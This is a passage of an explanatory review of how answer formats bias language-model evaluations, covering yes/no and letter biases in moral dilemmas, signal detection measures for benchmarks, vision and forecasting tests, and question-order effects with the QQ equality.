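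Letters can also bias answers. Sonnet 4.5 favored one letter over the other by 0.40, which would have distorted its score if Huang had not switched the letters' meanings. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive even to changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the morality of language models could not be upheld.

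GPT-5.6 Luna has the opposite pattern. With letters, it affirmed about 71% of the questions, where a consistent model would affirm 50%. But a researcher who asked it about approving and opposing, in both printed orders, would find almost no inconsistency and would probably conclude that it was unbiased. Luna's verdict attachment was nearly as large with the digits 1 and 2 (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39) as with letters. Sonnet 5's attachment was less stable, falling from +0.26 with letters to −0.10 with the signs.

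It is unclear why Luna's attachment does not appear when the model answers in words. Huang describes it as concealed, which could happen if a pull toward the word "no" canceled it. But Luna showed no such pull in tests with other words. It hardly favored either label when these were the Chinese words for yes and no (+0.02), and it favored "I do" over "I do not" by 0.29. The attachment may instead arise when a model has to translate its verdict into a code, in which case it would distort tests that use letters but not Luna's ordinary yes/no answers.

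### Are "approve" and "oppose" true opposites?

These calculations assume that anyone who does not approve of an act opposes it. As with the reversed F-scale items, this may be false. A respondent with no opinion could sincerely answer "no" to both questions, and one with mixed feelings could sincerely answer "yes" to both.

Huang gives two reasons to doubt that a lack of opinion explains Sonnet 4.5's answers. First, the models nearly always chose a course of action when they could answer in their own words. Second, GPT-5.4 mini found almost as many of the dilemmas close as Sonnet 4.5 did, yet had almost no word term. If closeness alone caused the double "no", both models should have shown it.

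The assumption matters more for Luna. Huang repeated the experiment on three models using whole-question rewordings like those of Cheung and colleagues, which ask about one course of action and then about its alternative. Luna's verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which is not clearly different from zero. Its yes/no answers also shifted toward "no", with the word term going from −0.03 to −0.29. The large attachment is therefore specific to Luna's answers about approving and opposing, rather than a general tendency to say yes, and might partly reflect a mixed view of the acts.

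Sonnet 4.5's result does not depend on the verbs in this way. Its contrast was −0.91 with "approve" and "oppose" and −0.96 with the rewritten questions. Haiku 4.5's went from −0.74 to −0.94. Both models lean heavily toward "no" with either wording, but the wording affects how strongly they lean.

### Ratings as a reference

A bias in the form of the answer matters most when a model has no strong preference between the two courses of action. Huang measured the strength of that preference without a yes/no question by having the models rate how acceptable each course was. The prompts used scales from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, running in either direction, and asked what was "acceptable", what was "right" or what someone "should" do. This made 24 versions, counting ratings of each course separately.

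The model's stance, θ, is the difference between its ratings of the two courses, averaged over the versions. It runs from −1, for a model that fully favors following a moral rule, to +1, for one that fully favors the course with the better consequences. A θ near zero means the dilemma is close to a tie for that model.

Ratings also vary with wording. The typical spread between wordings was 0.10 to 0.21 on this scale, depending on the configuration. In the median configuration, random variation between repeated answers accounted for only about a tenth of this variance. Repeating the same question would therefore leave most of the inconsistency in place, whereas averaging over different wordings reduces it.

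The reference can also show that an unusual answer is a real difference in judgment. On a dilemma about Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash had a θ of +0.99, while the other models averaged about −0.67. Huang checked Gemini's raw replies on the most unusual dilemmas. Its high scores matched the meaning of the scale even when the scale was reversed, and it chose the same course in its free-text answers.

### Robustness and saturation

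A small contrast can mean that a model resists changes of wording. It can also result from saturation, because a bias hardly shows on dilemmas that the model finds easy. Huang distinguishes these cases by modeling how the probability of choosing the course with the better consequences depends on θ:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

The sign is plus when choosing that course requires a "yes" and minus when it requires a "no". The parameter m is the model's susceptibility, or how far the answer word shifts its effective stance. A negative m means a bias toward "no". The parameter s describes how gradually the choice changes as θ changes. A model with a small s is decisive, because even a slight preference settles its answer. Huang fits the effect of position separately in the same way.

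Suppose a model has an m of −0.2 and an s of 0.1. On an exact tie, where θ is 0, it chooses the course with the better consequences 12% of the time if that requires a "yes" and 88% of the time if it requires a "no", a difference of 76 percentage points. On a dilemma where θ is 0.8, the probabilities are 99.8% and almost exactly 100%. The bias is equally strong in both cases but barely affects the choices in the second.

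Huang used the fit to examine three configurations with near-zero contrasts:

- GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had 17 of its 18 dilemmas close to a tie, so a bias should have been easy to see. Its estimated m was only −0.03, and Huang calls it robust.
- Gemini 3 Flash had just three dilemmas close to a tie. The fit suggests two opposing pulls, a large one toward "no" and a smaller one toward the first option, which saturation and partial cancellation kept out of the average.
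- Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive, with an s of 0.03, that only an almost perfect tie could have revealed a bias. Its susceptibility remains uncertain.

Even the result for GPT-5.4 mini needs two qualifications. The 95% interval for its m runs from −0.12 to +0.09, which includes a pull about as strong as the −0.11 estimated for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The fit also covers only the answer word and its position. When answering with letters, the same configuration had a verdict attachment of +0.22, so its yes/no answers were nearly balanced but its letter answers were not.

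If m and s describe the model rather than the particular stories, they should predict its answers to new stories. Huang tested this on Haiku 4.5 with ten new dilemmas, recording the predictions before decoding the yes/no replies. The fit predicted an average word term of −0.44 and a position term of −0.37, close to the observed values of −0.49 and −0.32. Its predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, correlating with the results at only 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position. For position, reusing the old average of −0.33 would have been more accurate. The test gives some support for using the fit to predict averages, but not to correct a single answer.

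### What requested reasoning changed

Users can request different amounts of reasoning before an answer, but a model may not produce the amount requested. On the low setting, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99.1% of calls, and GPT-5.6 Luna produced none in 60.5%. Given a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of seven tokens. Researchers who compare two settings may therefore be comparing conditions in which the model hardly reasoned.

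When models did reason at length, the largest biases shrank. Sonnet 4.5's contrast went from −0.91 to −0.22, Haiku 4.5's from −0.74 to −0.42 and Opus 5's from −0.32 to −0.04. Individual components changed less consistently. With maximum reasoning, Sonnet 4.6's position term shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, while its word term hardly changed (−0.15 to −0.16).

Two problems complicate the Sonnet 4.6 result. The main analysis could not parse about a third of the model's answers under maximum reasoning, nearly all because the model had put them in bold or italics with a full stop. Including most of those answers changes the word term to −0.11 but leaves the position term at −0.02. Huang also collected the maximum-reasoning data about two weeks after the rest, and the service may have changed in between. Between June and August, a related measure of position bias roughly halved even with reasoning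 turned off, although the model name did not change and the inconsistency between "approve" and "oppose" stayed the same. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning could therefore come from the later date.

A low reasoning setting introduced a bias in GPT-5.4 mini. Its contrast rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 on the low setting, then fell to +0.11 on the high one. Reasoning also affected Luna, but its contrast didn't show this, staying between −0.07 and −0.09 on all three settings. With letters, Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 without reasoning to +0.32 on the low setting and +0.22 on the high one.

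The OMIT experiments give another reason not to rely on a single score. Prompts that encouraged models to consider moral principles before answering made them less likely to say "no" to both versions of a scenario, but sometimes more likely to say "yes" to both, which is just as inconsistent.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

Since the inconsistency depends on the answer format, Huang also tried removing the format. One prompt asked the model what it would do, and told it that it had to decide on a single course of action and state it without using yes, no or a letter. A second model then classified the decision. The model facing the dilemma therefore had no answer word or label to favor.

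The approach could fail if models gave no clear decision, or if the model classifying their replies added its own bias. Neither problem was common. Huang collected 23,035 replies from 21 of the 23 configurations and had two judge models from different families classify them. Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether a reply contained a clear decision rather than which decision it was.

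Huang tested the judges for the same kinds of bias as the models under study. Changing the order of the options reversed none of 2,257 pairs of classifications, and replacing the labels with neutral ones reversed none of 1,123. In a blinded check of 120 difficult replies, Huang nearly always agreed with the judges on which course the model had chosen, but only 88% and 78% of the time on whether it had made a choice. Huang recommends leaving the small share of ambiguous replies unclassified.

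Judges can agree on what a reply decides even when the decision is biased, so their agreement shows only that they read the replies reliably. Comparing the free-text decisions with measures that do not depend on a single answer word gives better evidence of whether they express the model's considered judgment. Across dilemmas, the free-text decisions correlated at 0.87 with the ratings in the median configuration, and equally well with the yes/no answers after averaging over "approve" and "oppose". A correlation cannot reveal a constant shift, so a model's free-text answers could still favor inaction by the same amount in every dilemma.

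## Yes/no benchmarks with correct answers: ability and threshold

Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so Huang could only compare a model's answers with one another. When questions have correct answers, a researcher can measure how well a model distinguishes yes items from no items separately from how much evidence it needs before answering "yes", whereas a plain score combines the two. Psychologists have separated these measures since the 1950s using signal detection theory.

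### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that each question gives the respondent some amount of evidence for "yes", and that the respondent says "yes" when this amount exceeds a threshold. Questions whose correct answer is "yes" produce more evidence on average than questions whose correct answer is "no", but the amounts overlap, so every threshold causes some errors.

The calculation uses two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of yes items to which the respondent says "yes", and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of no items to which they also say "yes". The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Then:

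d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Sensitivity, d', is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence for yes items and the average for no items. It is zero for a respondent who cannot tell yes items from no items. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means that the respondent says "yes" readily, and a positive c means that they say it reluctantly.

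Suppose model A says "yes" to 90% of the items whose correct answer is "yes" and 50% of the items whose correct answer is "no", while model B says "yes" to 50% and 10%, respectively. Both have a d' of 1.28, but c is −0.64 for A and +0.64 for B. On a test with equal numbers of yes and no items, both score 70%. If 80% of the items are yes items, A scores 82% and B scores 58%. If 20% are yes items, A scores 58% and B scores 82%.

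A lean toward "yes" or "no" can improve accuracy when one answer is correct more often than the other. If p is the base rate, the threshold that gives the highest accuracy is c = ln[(1 − p)/p]/d'. For these two models and a base rate of 80%, that is −1.08, so even A says "yes" less readily than it should on that test. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) examined whether models adjust in this way when a prompt states the base rate and asks them to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Base models adjusted their answers too little for the stated rate, and most versions with assistant training adjusted them too much.

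The formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for both kinds of item, and a single pair of rates is not enough to check this. They also fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. To avoid this, researchers usually add 0.5 to each count of "yes" answers and 1 to each number of items. With this correction and 50 items of each kind, a model that always says "yes" has a rate of 0.99 for both kinds, a d' of 0 and a c of −2.33.

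### What the usual scores hide

The table compares A and B with a respondent who says "yes" to everything without reading it.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 50% yes items | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Accuracy, 80% yes items | 82% | 58% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| F1, 50% yes items | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
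| Worse of the two per-answer accuracies | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Balanced accuracy, in which yes items and no items count equally, gives A and B the same score although they need opposite corrections. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found two real models like this on When2Call, a benchmark about when a model should call an outside tool. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples.

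Balanced accuracy also falls as the threshold moves away from the middle. With the same d' of 1.28 but a c of zero, A and B would each score 74%. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) has a table that converts d' into balanced accuracy, in which 1.0 corresponds to 69% and 2.0 to 84%, but those figures are right only for a model with no lean toward yes or no.

F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) with recall (another name for the hit rate). Correct "no" answers don't count toward F1, so it favors models that say "yes". In the table, B has a lower F1 than a respondent who ignores the questions.

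The area under the curve requires a graded score for each item, such as the probability of "yes". It is the chance that a randomly chosen yes item scores higher than a randomly chosen no item, so it does not depend on the threshold and does not show how well the model answers in practice. In a pilot study, Laubrock had four commercial models judge short German chat messages, some by students and others by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. No model labeled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI. Yet Opus 4.6's confidence ratings gave an area of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt, so it could often tell the messages apart and mainly needed a lower threshold. GPT-5.4-mini's area was 0.20 to 0.34. It tended to rate the students' messages as more AI-like than the AI messages, so a lower threshold would mostly have made it label more students' messages as AI.

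An area below 0.5, or a negative d', is therefore a different kind of failure from a lean. Laubrock points out that a lean moves the threshold equally for all items, so it cannot make the evidence favor the wrong answer.

### Twenty-nine models on "probably" and "might"

The last measure in the table, the competence floor, comes from *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* by Hasan, Greff and Grissom. Their 14,320 prompts test simple inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". In one prompt, the premise is that Savir is probably going to be at the party, and the question is "Is it true that Savir might be at the party?" The correct answer is "yes". In another, the premise is that Savir might be at the party, and the question is whether he probably will be, which does not follow. The researchers also asked each question in a negated form,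 such as "Is it false that...?", which reverses the correct answer in their key.

Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5, the level expected from coin-flipping, and 11 were below 0.3. Overall accuracy can be misleading. Qwen3 0.6B scored 54.8% by answering "yes" to nearly everything, getting 94% of the yes items right but only 9.5% of the no items. In three of the four families with several sizes, larger models tended to lean less, though not at every step up in size. The researchers turned reasoning off where they could, so the results describe immediate answers.

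A model with a floor below 0.5 can still have ability. Model B has a floor of 0.5 and a d' of 1.28, and a stronger lean would lower its floor without reducing its sensitivity. In the study, Granite 3.2 8B got 29% of the yes items and 89% of the no items right, which gives a floor of 0.29 and a d' of about 0.6. Gemma 3 270M got 58% and 41% right, which gives a higher floor of 0.41 but a d' of about zero. The floor is good for detecting models that always give the same answer, but here it ranks Gemma above Granite, which has more ability.

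The answer key also lowers the floor of strong models, because the correct answer to some negated questions is debatable. For example, if Savir might be at the party, is it false that it is probable he will be there? The keyed answer is "yes", but the premise doesn't settle the question, and a careful reasoner could say "no". Claude Opus 4.7 matched the key on only 25% of negated questions about invalid inferences. Its floor was 0.57 overall and 0.87 on questions without negation. Gemma 4 31B's floor rose from 0.68 to 0.98 on the same comparison, and it made almost no errors when asked explicitly whether a conclusion was "valid" or "invalid". The number of models with a floor above 0.5 barely changed, from 9 to 10. Many models therefore have a strong lean even without negation, but the best ones reason much better on these items than their overall floor suggests.

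The form of the negation had a larger effect than most other changes of wording. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" with versions using "not correct" and "not valid". Average accuracy was 52.3% with "in-" and 33.6% with "not". Gemma 4 12B had the largest drop, from 77.6% to 13.7%, while its share of "yes" answers rose from 10% to 76%.

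Gemma 4 12B's accuracy of 13.7% is too far below chance to be explained by ignorance. "Is it not correct that he might be there?" can be read as a request for agreement, like "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" in the study by Huang and colleagues. On that reading, the correct answers reverse and the model would be right 86% of the time. The low accuracy probably reflects an ambiguous question more than a failure of logic, and a benchmark designer can avoid the ambiguity by writing "incorrect" instead of "not correct".

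### When a tool would help

The criterion c from an ordinary benchmark has no fixed zero, because it measures the threshold relative to the average yes item and the average no item. Replacing easy no items with harder ones changes c even if the model stays the same. Dong and colleagues built FLIPACT to provide a common scale. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise.

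The questions come in groups of four. One group pairs each of two devices, a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier, with each of two rooms, one very dry and one dangerously wet. The humidifier is right for the dry room but wrong for the wet one, so a model that answers based only on what a humidifier does gets one of those two questions wrong.

A rule computes how much evidence there is for using the tool. If v is the distance of the situation from normal and e is the tool's effect, the score is:

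ΔU = |v| − |v + e|

The very dry room is at −2 and the humidifier adds 2, so the score is 2 − 0 = +2. The dangerously wet room is at +3, and the same humidifier gives 3 − 5 = −2. "Yes" is correct whenever the score is above zero. The researchers then fit a curve to each model's answers:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ)))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, not the tool's effect. The slope a measures sensitivity, and τ (tau) is the score at which the model would answer "yes" half the time. A positive τ means the model answers "yes" less often than the rule warrants.

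Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Of the 21 that answered without reasoning and had a well-determined τ, 18 had a positive τ. The median model approved 47% of helpful actions and 15% of harmful ones. It also approved 40% of actions that slightly overshoot and leave the situation no better, which suggests that the models' answers depend on whether a tool works in the right direction but not on whether it does too much. In nine of the 21 models, the share of "yes" answers never reached one half at any score, so their τ is extrapolated and its sign is more reliable than its exact size.

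Model size does not determine the threshold. Two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. When models were allowed to reason before answering, sensitivity clearly improved only in those with four billion parameters or fewer. In several larger models, reasoning mainly brought the criterion closer to zero.

A model that is reluctant to say "yes" may still just prefer the word "no". To check for this, Dong and colleagues asked 16 models reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means that the tool should be used. As with balanced keying, half the sum of the two criteria (after recoding) gives the evidence threshold, and half the difference gives the preference for "no".

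For Qwen3.5-27B, the criteria were +3.07 and about −3.41, which gives a threshold of −0.17 and a word preference of +3.24. Its apparent caution was almost entirely a tendency to say "no". Two other Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B gave the same result. For Gemma 2 27B, the criteria were +2.50 and about +3.10, which gives a threshold of +2.80 and almost no word preference. It rejected the tool whether that required a "yes" or a "no". The other 11 models also stayed conservative after the researchers removed the word preference, though some of the fits to the reversed questions were poor.

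Sensitivity on FLIPACT predicted sensitivity on three of four other benchmarks about when to act, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.70. The threshold did not transfer in the same way, and its correlation with the threshold on When2Call was −0.01. A model that is cautious on FLIPACT may be quick to call a software tool, so researchers have to measure the threshold on the task they are studying.

### Moving the threshold without improving the model

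If sensitivity and criterion are separate, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Dong and colleagues tried this with steering, adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations while it answers. They derived the pattern from the difference between the model's activations when it answered "yes" and when it answered "no". To make the change permanent, they then trained an unsteered copy of each model to reproduce the steered model's answers. The table gives the results on questions they left out of the training.

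| Model | Criterion τ | Sensitivity a | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +2.33 → −2.11 | 0.47 → 0.55 | 60% → 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.88 → +0.86 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 65% → 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +2.17 → +0.30 | 0.36 → 0.35 | 59% → 61% |
| Mistral Small 24B | +3.47 → +0.19 | 0.59 → 0.42 | 59% → 62% |

All four criteria moved toward "yes", three of them by a statistically significant amount. No change in sensitivity was significant, but this doesn't show that sensitivity stayed the same. The data rule out a change of more than 0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, but are inconclusive for the other two models. Other benchmarks provide better evidence that sensitivity was stable, because the area under the curve stayed within 0.02 of its earlier value for every model.

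The models also applied the new threshold on six benchmarks they had not trained on. Balanced accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had been too cautious, but it usually fell or stayed about the same where the model had already been too ready to act, and Mistral lost about ten points on one such benchmark. On FLIPACT, most of the shift changed direction when the questions were reversed, so the training had largely taught the models to prefer the word "yes". Some of the effect was more general, because in the two models tested for it, willingness to act also increased on benchmarks without yes/no answers, and by more than a simple preference for "yes" produced.

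Training on the correct answers had a much larger effect. It raised accuracy on the held-out questions by 17 to 24 points and brought the criterion close to zero, although the gain in sensitivity did not transfer to other benchmarks. Correcting a model's bias toward yes or no can recover the few points lost to a badly placed threshold, but it cannot give the model knowledge it lacks.

### Objects in pictures

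Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, were among the early models reported to lean toward "yes". The standard test is POPE, from 2023, which asks questions such as "Is there a refrigerator in the image?" Half the objects asked about are in the image. The absent objects are chosen at random in one version and from common objects in another. The "adversarial" version uses absent objects that often appear alongside those in the image.

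Some of the reported lean may come from how researchers read the answers. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, examined LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that many studies use. Its vocabulary has several tokens for "yes" and "no", which differ in capitalization or a leading space. One scoring method compares the probabilities of two lower-case tokens that the model never produced in 9,000 answers. On the adversarial version of POPE, this method gives a "yes" rate of 76% and an F1 of 0.76. Reading the tokens the model actually produces gives a "yes" rate of 45% and an F1 of 0.82. By the formulas above, the criterion changes from about −0.9 to +0.2, so the scoring error makes a model that leans slightly toward "no" appear to lean strongly toward "yes". Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed six papers and found none that stated its scoring method, so it is unclear how many published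 results have this problem.

The same model does lean strongly toward "yes" on other benchmarks. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" more than 90% of the time on three benchmarks where about half the correct answers were "yes". These benchmarks pair questions that have nearly identical images or captions but opposite answers. The researchers traced part of the lean to the model's later layers, which heavily weighted the fixed text at the start of the prompt. Shifting that weight to the image and the question reduced the "yes" rate on all six of their benchmarks and improved accuracy on five.

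Newer models vary in how often they say "yes". According to *To See or To Please* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B answers "yes" to 43–50% of POPE questions and Qwen3-VL-32B to 41.5–51.5%, depending on the version of POPE. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports 68% for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the adversarial version. The lean toward "yes" can still be extreme on other tasks. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) tested models on famous visual illusions, some altered so that the illusion no longer held. The models were nearly always right about the originals but scored well below chance on the altered images, because they kept saying the illusion was there.

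A model's "yes" rate can rise without a change in its threshold. On both the random and adversarial versions of POPE, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy and "yes" rate imply that it recognized about 83% of the objects that were present. Its false alarms rose from almost none on the random version to about 20% on the adversarial one, where the absent objects were more plausible. This rise mainly reflects lower sensitivity on harder items. Errors in the answer key can also look like a lean toward "yes", because a model that correctly reports an object the key lists as absent is scored as giving a false alarm. *RePOPE* (2025) found that labeling errors are unevenly spread across the versions of POPE and that correcting them changes the ranking of models.

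Training can make a vision model say "yes" more often or less often. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to distinguish right answers from closely similar wrong ones. One version of the training raised its "yes" rate on adversarial POPE from 43% to 86% and cut its accuracy from 82% to 61%. A corrected version still raised the "yes" rate to 62%. *VaPR* (2025) trained three families of models to prefer better answers over worse ones, and they then said "no" more often than "yes" on a benchmark where they had favored "yes". The paper attributes this shift to better perception and reasoning, but a change in threshold alone would have the same effect on the share of "yes" answers.

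### Forecasts of future events

Forecasting questions have correct answers that nobody knows yet. A model usually answers with a probability instead of yes or no, so researchers can check for a bias toward either answer by comparing the average forecast with the share of events that happened. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, did this with twelve models and 31 questions from a public tournament. The average forecast was about 57%, but only 14 of the events (45%) occurred. The researchers called this an acquiescence effect.

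Thirty-one questions are too few to be confident of that. If each event had a 57% chance of happening, 14 or fewer of the 31 would happen about 12% of the time. On larger sets of questions, models still overestimate somewhat. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, while 29% of the events happened. Either acquiescence or caution would explain this. A forecaster who moves toward 50% when unsure will overestimate events that usually don't happen, even with no bias toward "yes". Reversing the question would distinguish the two, because a cautious forecaster would then overestimate the chance of "no" by the same amount.

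*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used yes/no questions and paired each real scientific result with an altered version that had not come true. When asked whether a method would enhance the pain relief of opioids in mice without increasing side effects, GPT-5.4 answered "no", though a study reported that it did. It answered "yes" to a version in which the pain relief did not improve.

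Of the six models, Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.4 favored "yes", DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced and the others favored "no". After a correction for these leans, all six scored between 45% and 53%, where chance is 50%. Wu and colleagues add that the models did worse than a forecaster who always says "no", who would score 57%. That comparison is unfair to the models, because 57% is an uncorrected score and the same correction would reduce it to 50%. The near-chance scores are more informative, since they show that the models had almost no ability to tell the real results from the altered ones once the lean was removed. People could do better on such questions. On 100 events in AI research, people with the same background material as GPT-4o answered 73% correctly, compared with 52.5% for the model.

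## Order effects: earlier questions and earlier options

Reversed questions and balanced keying can remove a bias that stays the same across items, but an answer can also change because of the questions asked before it. This is called a question-order effect. Option order, the order of the permitted answers within a question, can cause the position effects discussed earlier. With a language model, a researcher can prevent question-order effects by asking each question in a new conversation, but the answer options still have to come in some order.

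### How one question changes the next

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they thought Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and whether they thought Al Gore was. Half were asked about Clinton first, and half about Gore first. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) reports that 50% called Clinton honest when his question came first and 57% when it came second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. Gore's lead was 18 points when each man's question came first, but only 3 points when it came second. A constant tendency to say yes cannot explain the change, because both halves answered the same two questions in the same form.

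Clinton's and Gore's ratings moved toward each other, which survey researchers call assimilation. The opposite is contrast, in which the second answer moves away from the first. David Moore, who compared several Gallup experiments in a 2002 article, thought people saw the two men as similar, so their opinion of one carried over to the other.

Moore distinguished four types of question-order effect, and the table gives an example of each. Its figures include only people who gave one of the two main answers to both questions, so those for Clinton and Gore are a little higher than the ones above.

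| Pair of questions | Agreement in first place | Agreement in second place | Moore's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton / Gore is honest (1997) | 53% / 76% | 59% / 67% | Consistency |
| Gingrich / Dole is honest (1995) | 48% / 69% | 41% / 71% | Contrast |
| Many white people dislike black people / many black people dislike white people (1996) | 42% / 46% | 54% / 56% | Additive |
| Pete Rose / Joe Jackson should be eligible for the baseball Hall of Fame (1999) | 66% / 48% | 54% / 36% | Subtractive |

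Moore calls assimilation between two ratings "consistency." In the additive case, asking either question first raised agreement with the other, and in the subtractive case, it lowered agreement.

A question can also change the next answer by invoking a rule of fairness, which Stark and colleagues (2020) call the norm of even-handedness in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*. In 1948, researchers asked Americans whether the United States should let communist reporters in to send news back to their own countries. Stark and colleagues report that 37% said yes when this question came first, but 73% did when it followed a question about whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. People who have just claimed a right for their own side find it hard to refuse the other side the same right. Schuman and Presser later repeated the experiment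 and made it a standard example of a question-order effect.

In other cases, the earlier question brings a subject to mind. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a poll from December 2008 in which 78% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. The figure was 88% among those who had just said whether they approved of George W. Bush's performance as president.

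### The QQ equality

These effects differ in size and direction, but many of them share a regularity called the QQ equality, short for "quantum question". It concerns the chance that a person gives different answers to the two questions, "yes" to one and "no" to the other. If one group answers question A first and another group answers question B first, the equality states that this chance is the same in both groups:

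P(yes to A, then no to B) + P(no to A, then yes to B) = P(yes to B, then no to A) + P(no to B, then yes to A)

Researchers write q for the left side minus the right side, so the equality holds when q is 0. When the Clinton question came first, 4.5% of people trusted only Clinton and 17.7% trusted only Gore, about 22.1% in total. When the Gore question came first, 2.6% trusted only Clinton and 19.9% trusted only Gore, about 22.5% in total. The share of people giving different answers to the two questions hardly changed, although the share trusting Gore fell by more than nine points when his question came second.

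One poll cannot establish the equality very precisely. With about 440 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on q is about 5.5 points either way. In one of Wang and Busemeyer's laboratory experiments, q was 7.6 points, and the equality still passed the statistical test because each group had only about 110 people. *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) provides better evidence. It tests the equality on 72 data sets, 70 of them from national surveys with 651 to 3,006 participants each, and reports strong support for it.

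It does have exceptions. In the poll about Rose and Jackson, 34% of people gave different answers to the two questions when the Rose question came first, and 19% did when the Jackson question came first. Wang and Busemeyer attribute this to the interviewers explaining each player's gambling scandal just before asking about him, so people had heard new information as well as answered the first question before they reached the second. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after the poll was public.

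The equality follows from a model that uses the probability rules of quantum physics. In this model, answering a question changes the respondent's state of mind, and the second answer depends on the new state. The rules also make the chance of moving from one state to another the same in both directions. Wang and Busemeyer prove that q must then be 0 for any questions and order effects of any size. They argue that ordinary models of belief change generally don't have this property.

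However, passing the test does not show that a respondent works this way. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that a simple classical model passes it too. Let u be the chance of a "yes" to question A when it comes first, and v the same for question B. With probability r, the respondent just repeats their first answer. Otherwise, they answer the second question as if nobody had asked the first. Their answers can differ only if they do not repeat, so the chance of different answers when A comes first is:

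(1 − r)[u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v]

Swapping u and v leaves this expression unchanged, so the chance that the answers differ is the same whether A or B comes first. Suppose that u is 0.5, v is 0.8 and r is 0.4. Agreement with B falls from 80% when B comes first to 68% when it comes second, and agreement with A rises from 50% when A comes first to 62% when it comes second. The answers differ 30% of the time in either order.

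The repetition model is too simple to describe how people answer. It always moves the two answers toward each other by equal amounts, so it cannot produce Moore's contrast, additive or subtractive effects. It also predicts larger order effects for pairs of questions whose results differ more when each is asked first. Kang notes that Wang and colleagues looked for this relationship in the human data and found almost none (a correlation of 0.04). So although the model shows that passing the test doesn't prove a quantum-like process, it doesn't explain why people pass it so often.

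A tendency to agree can break the equality. If the respondent in the example repeats 50% of their "yes" answers but 30% of their "no" answers, their two answers differ 33% of the time when A comes first and 27% of the time when B does. Kang shows that this asymmetry should make q proportional to the difference between u and v, so a researcher could in principle look for it across many pairs of questions.

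### Kang's test of a small open model

Kang applied the QQ test to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with four billion parameters. Ten of the 18 question pairs came from old surveys, including the one about Clinton and Gore. Three more repeated old pairs with different names, such as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, to check whether the model had memorized published results. The other five were new.

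For each pair of questions, Kang asked the first question and recorded the probabilities of the two answers. Kang then wrote each answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, and asked the second question. Combining the probabilities gives the chance of every pair of answers, including pairs the model would almost never produce by itself. For the 13 question pairs based on surveys, the model answered A or B, and Kang ran each pair twice, swapping the meanings of the letters the second time.

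Thirteen of the 18 pairs failed the test, meaning q was more than two percentage points from 0. But this result is little evidence of how the model responds, because its answers were saturated in 17 of the 18 pairs. Kang counts a pair as saturated if the model put more than 99% of the probability on one answer at over half of the measured points. When a model is this certain, its two answers either almost always differ or almost never do, so q tends to be close to −1, 0 or +1.

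One pair passed even though reversing the question order changed agreement with each question by 39 percentage points. With question A first, the model said "yes" to both questions with a probability of 39% and "no" to both with 61%. With question B first, it said "no" to both every time. The two answers always matched in both orders, so q was 0.

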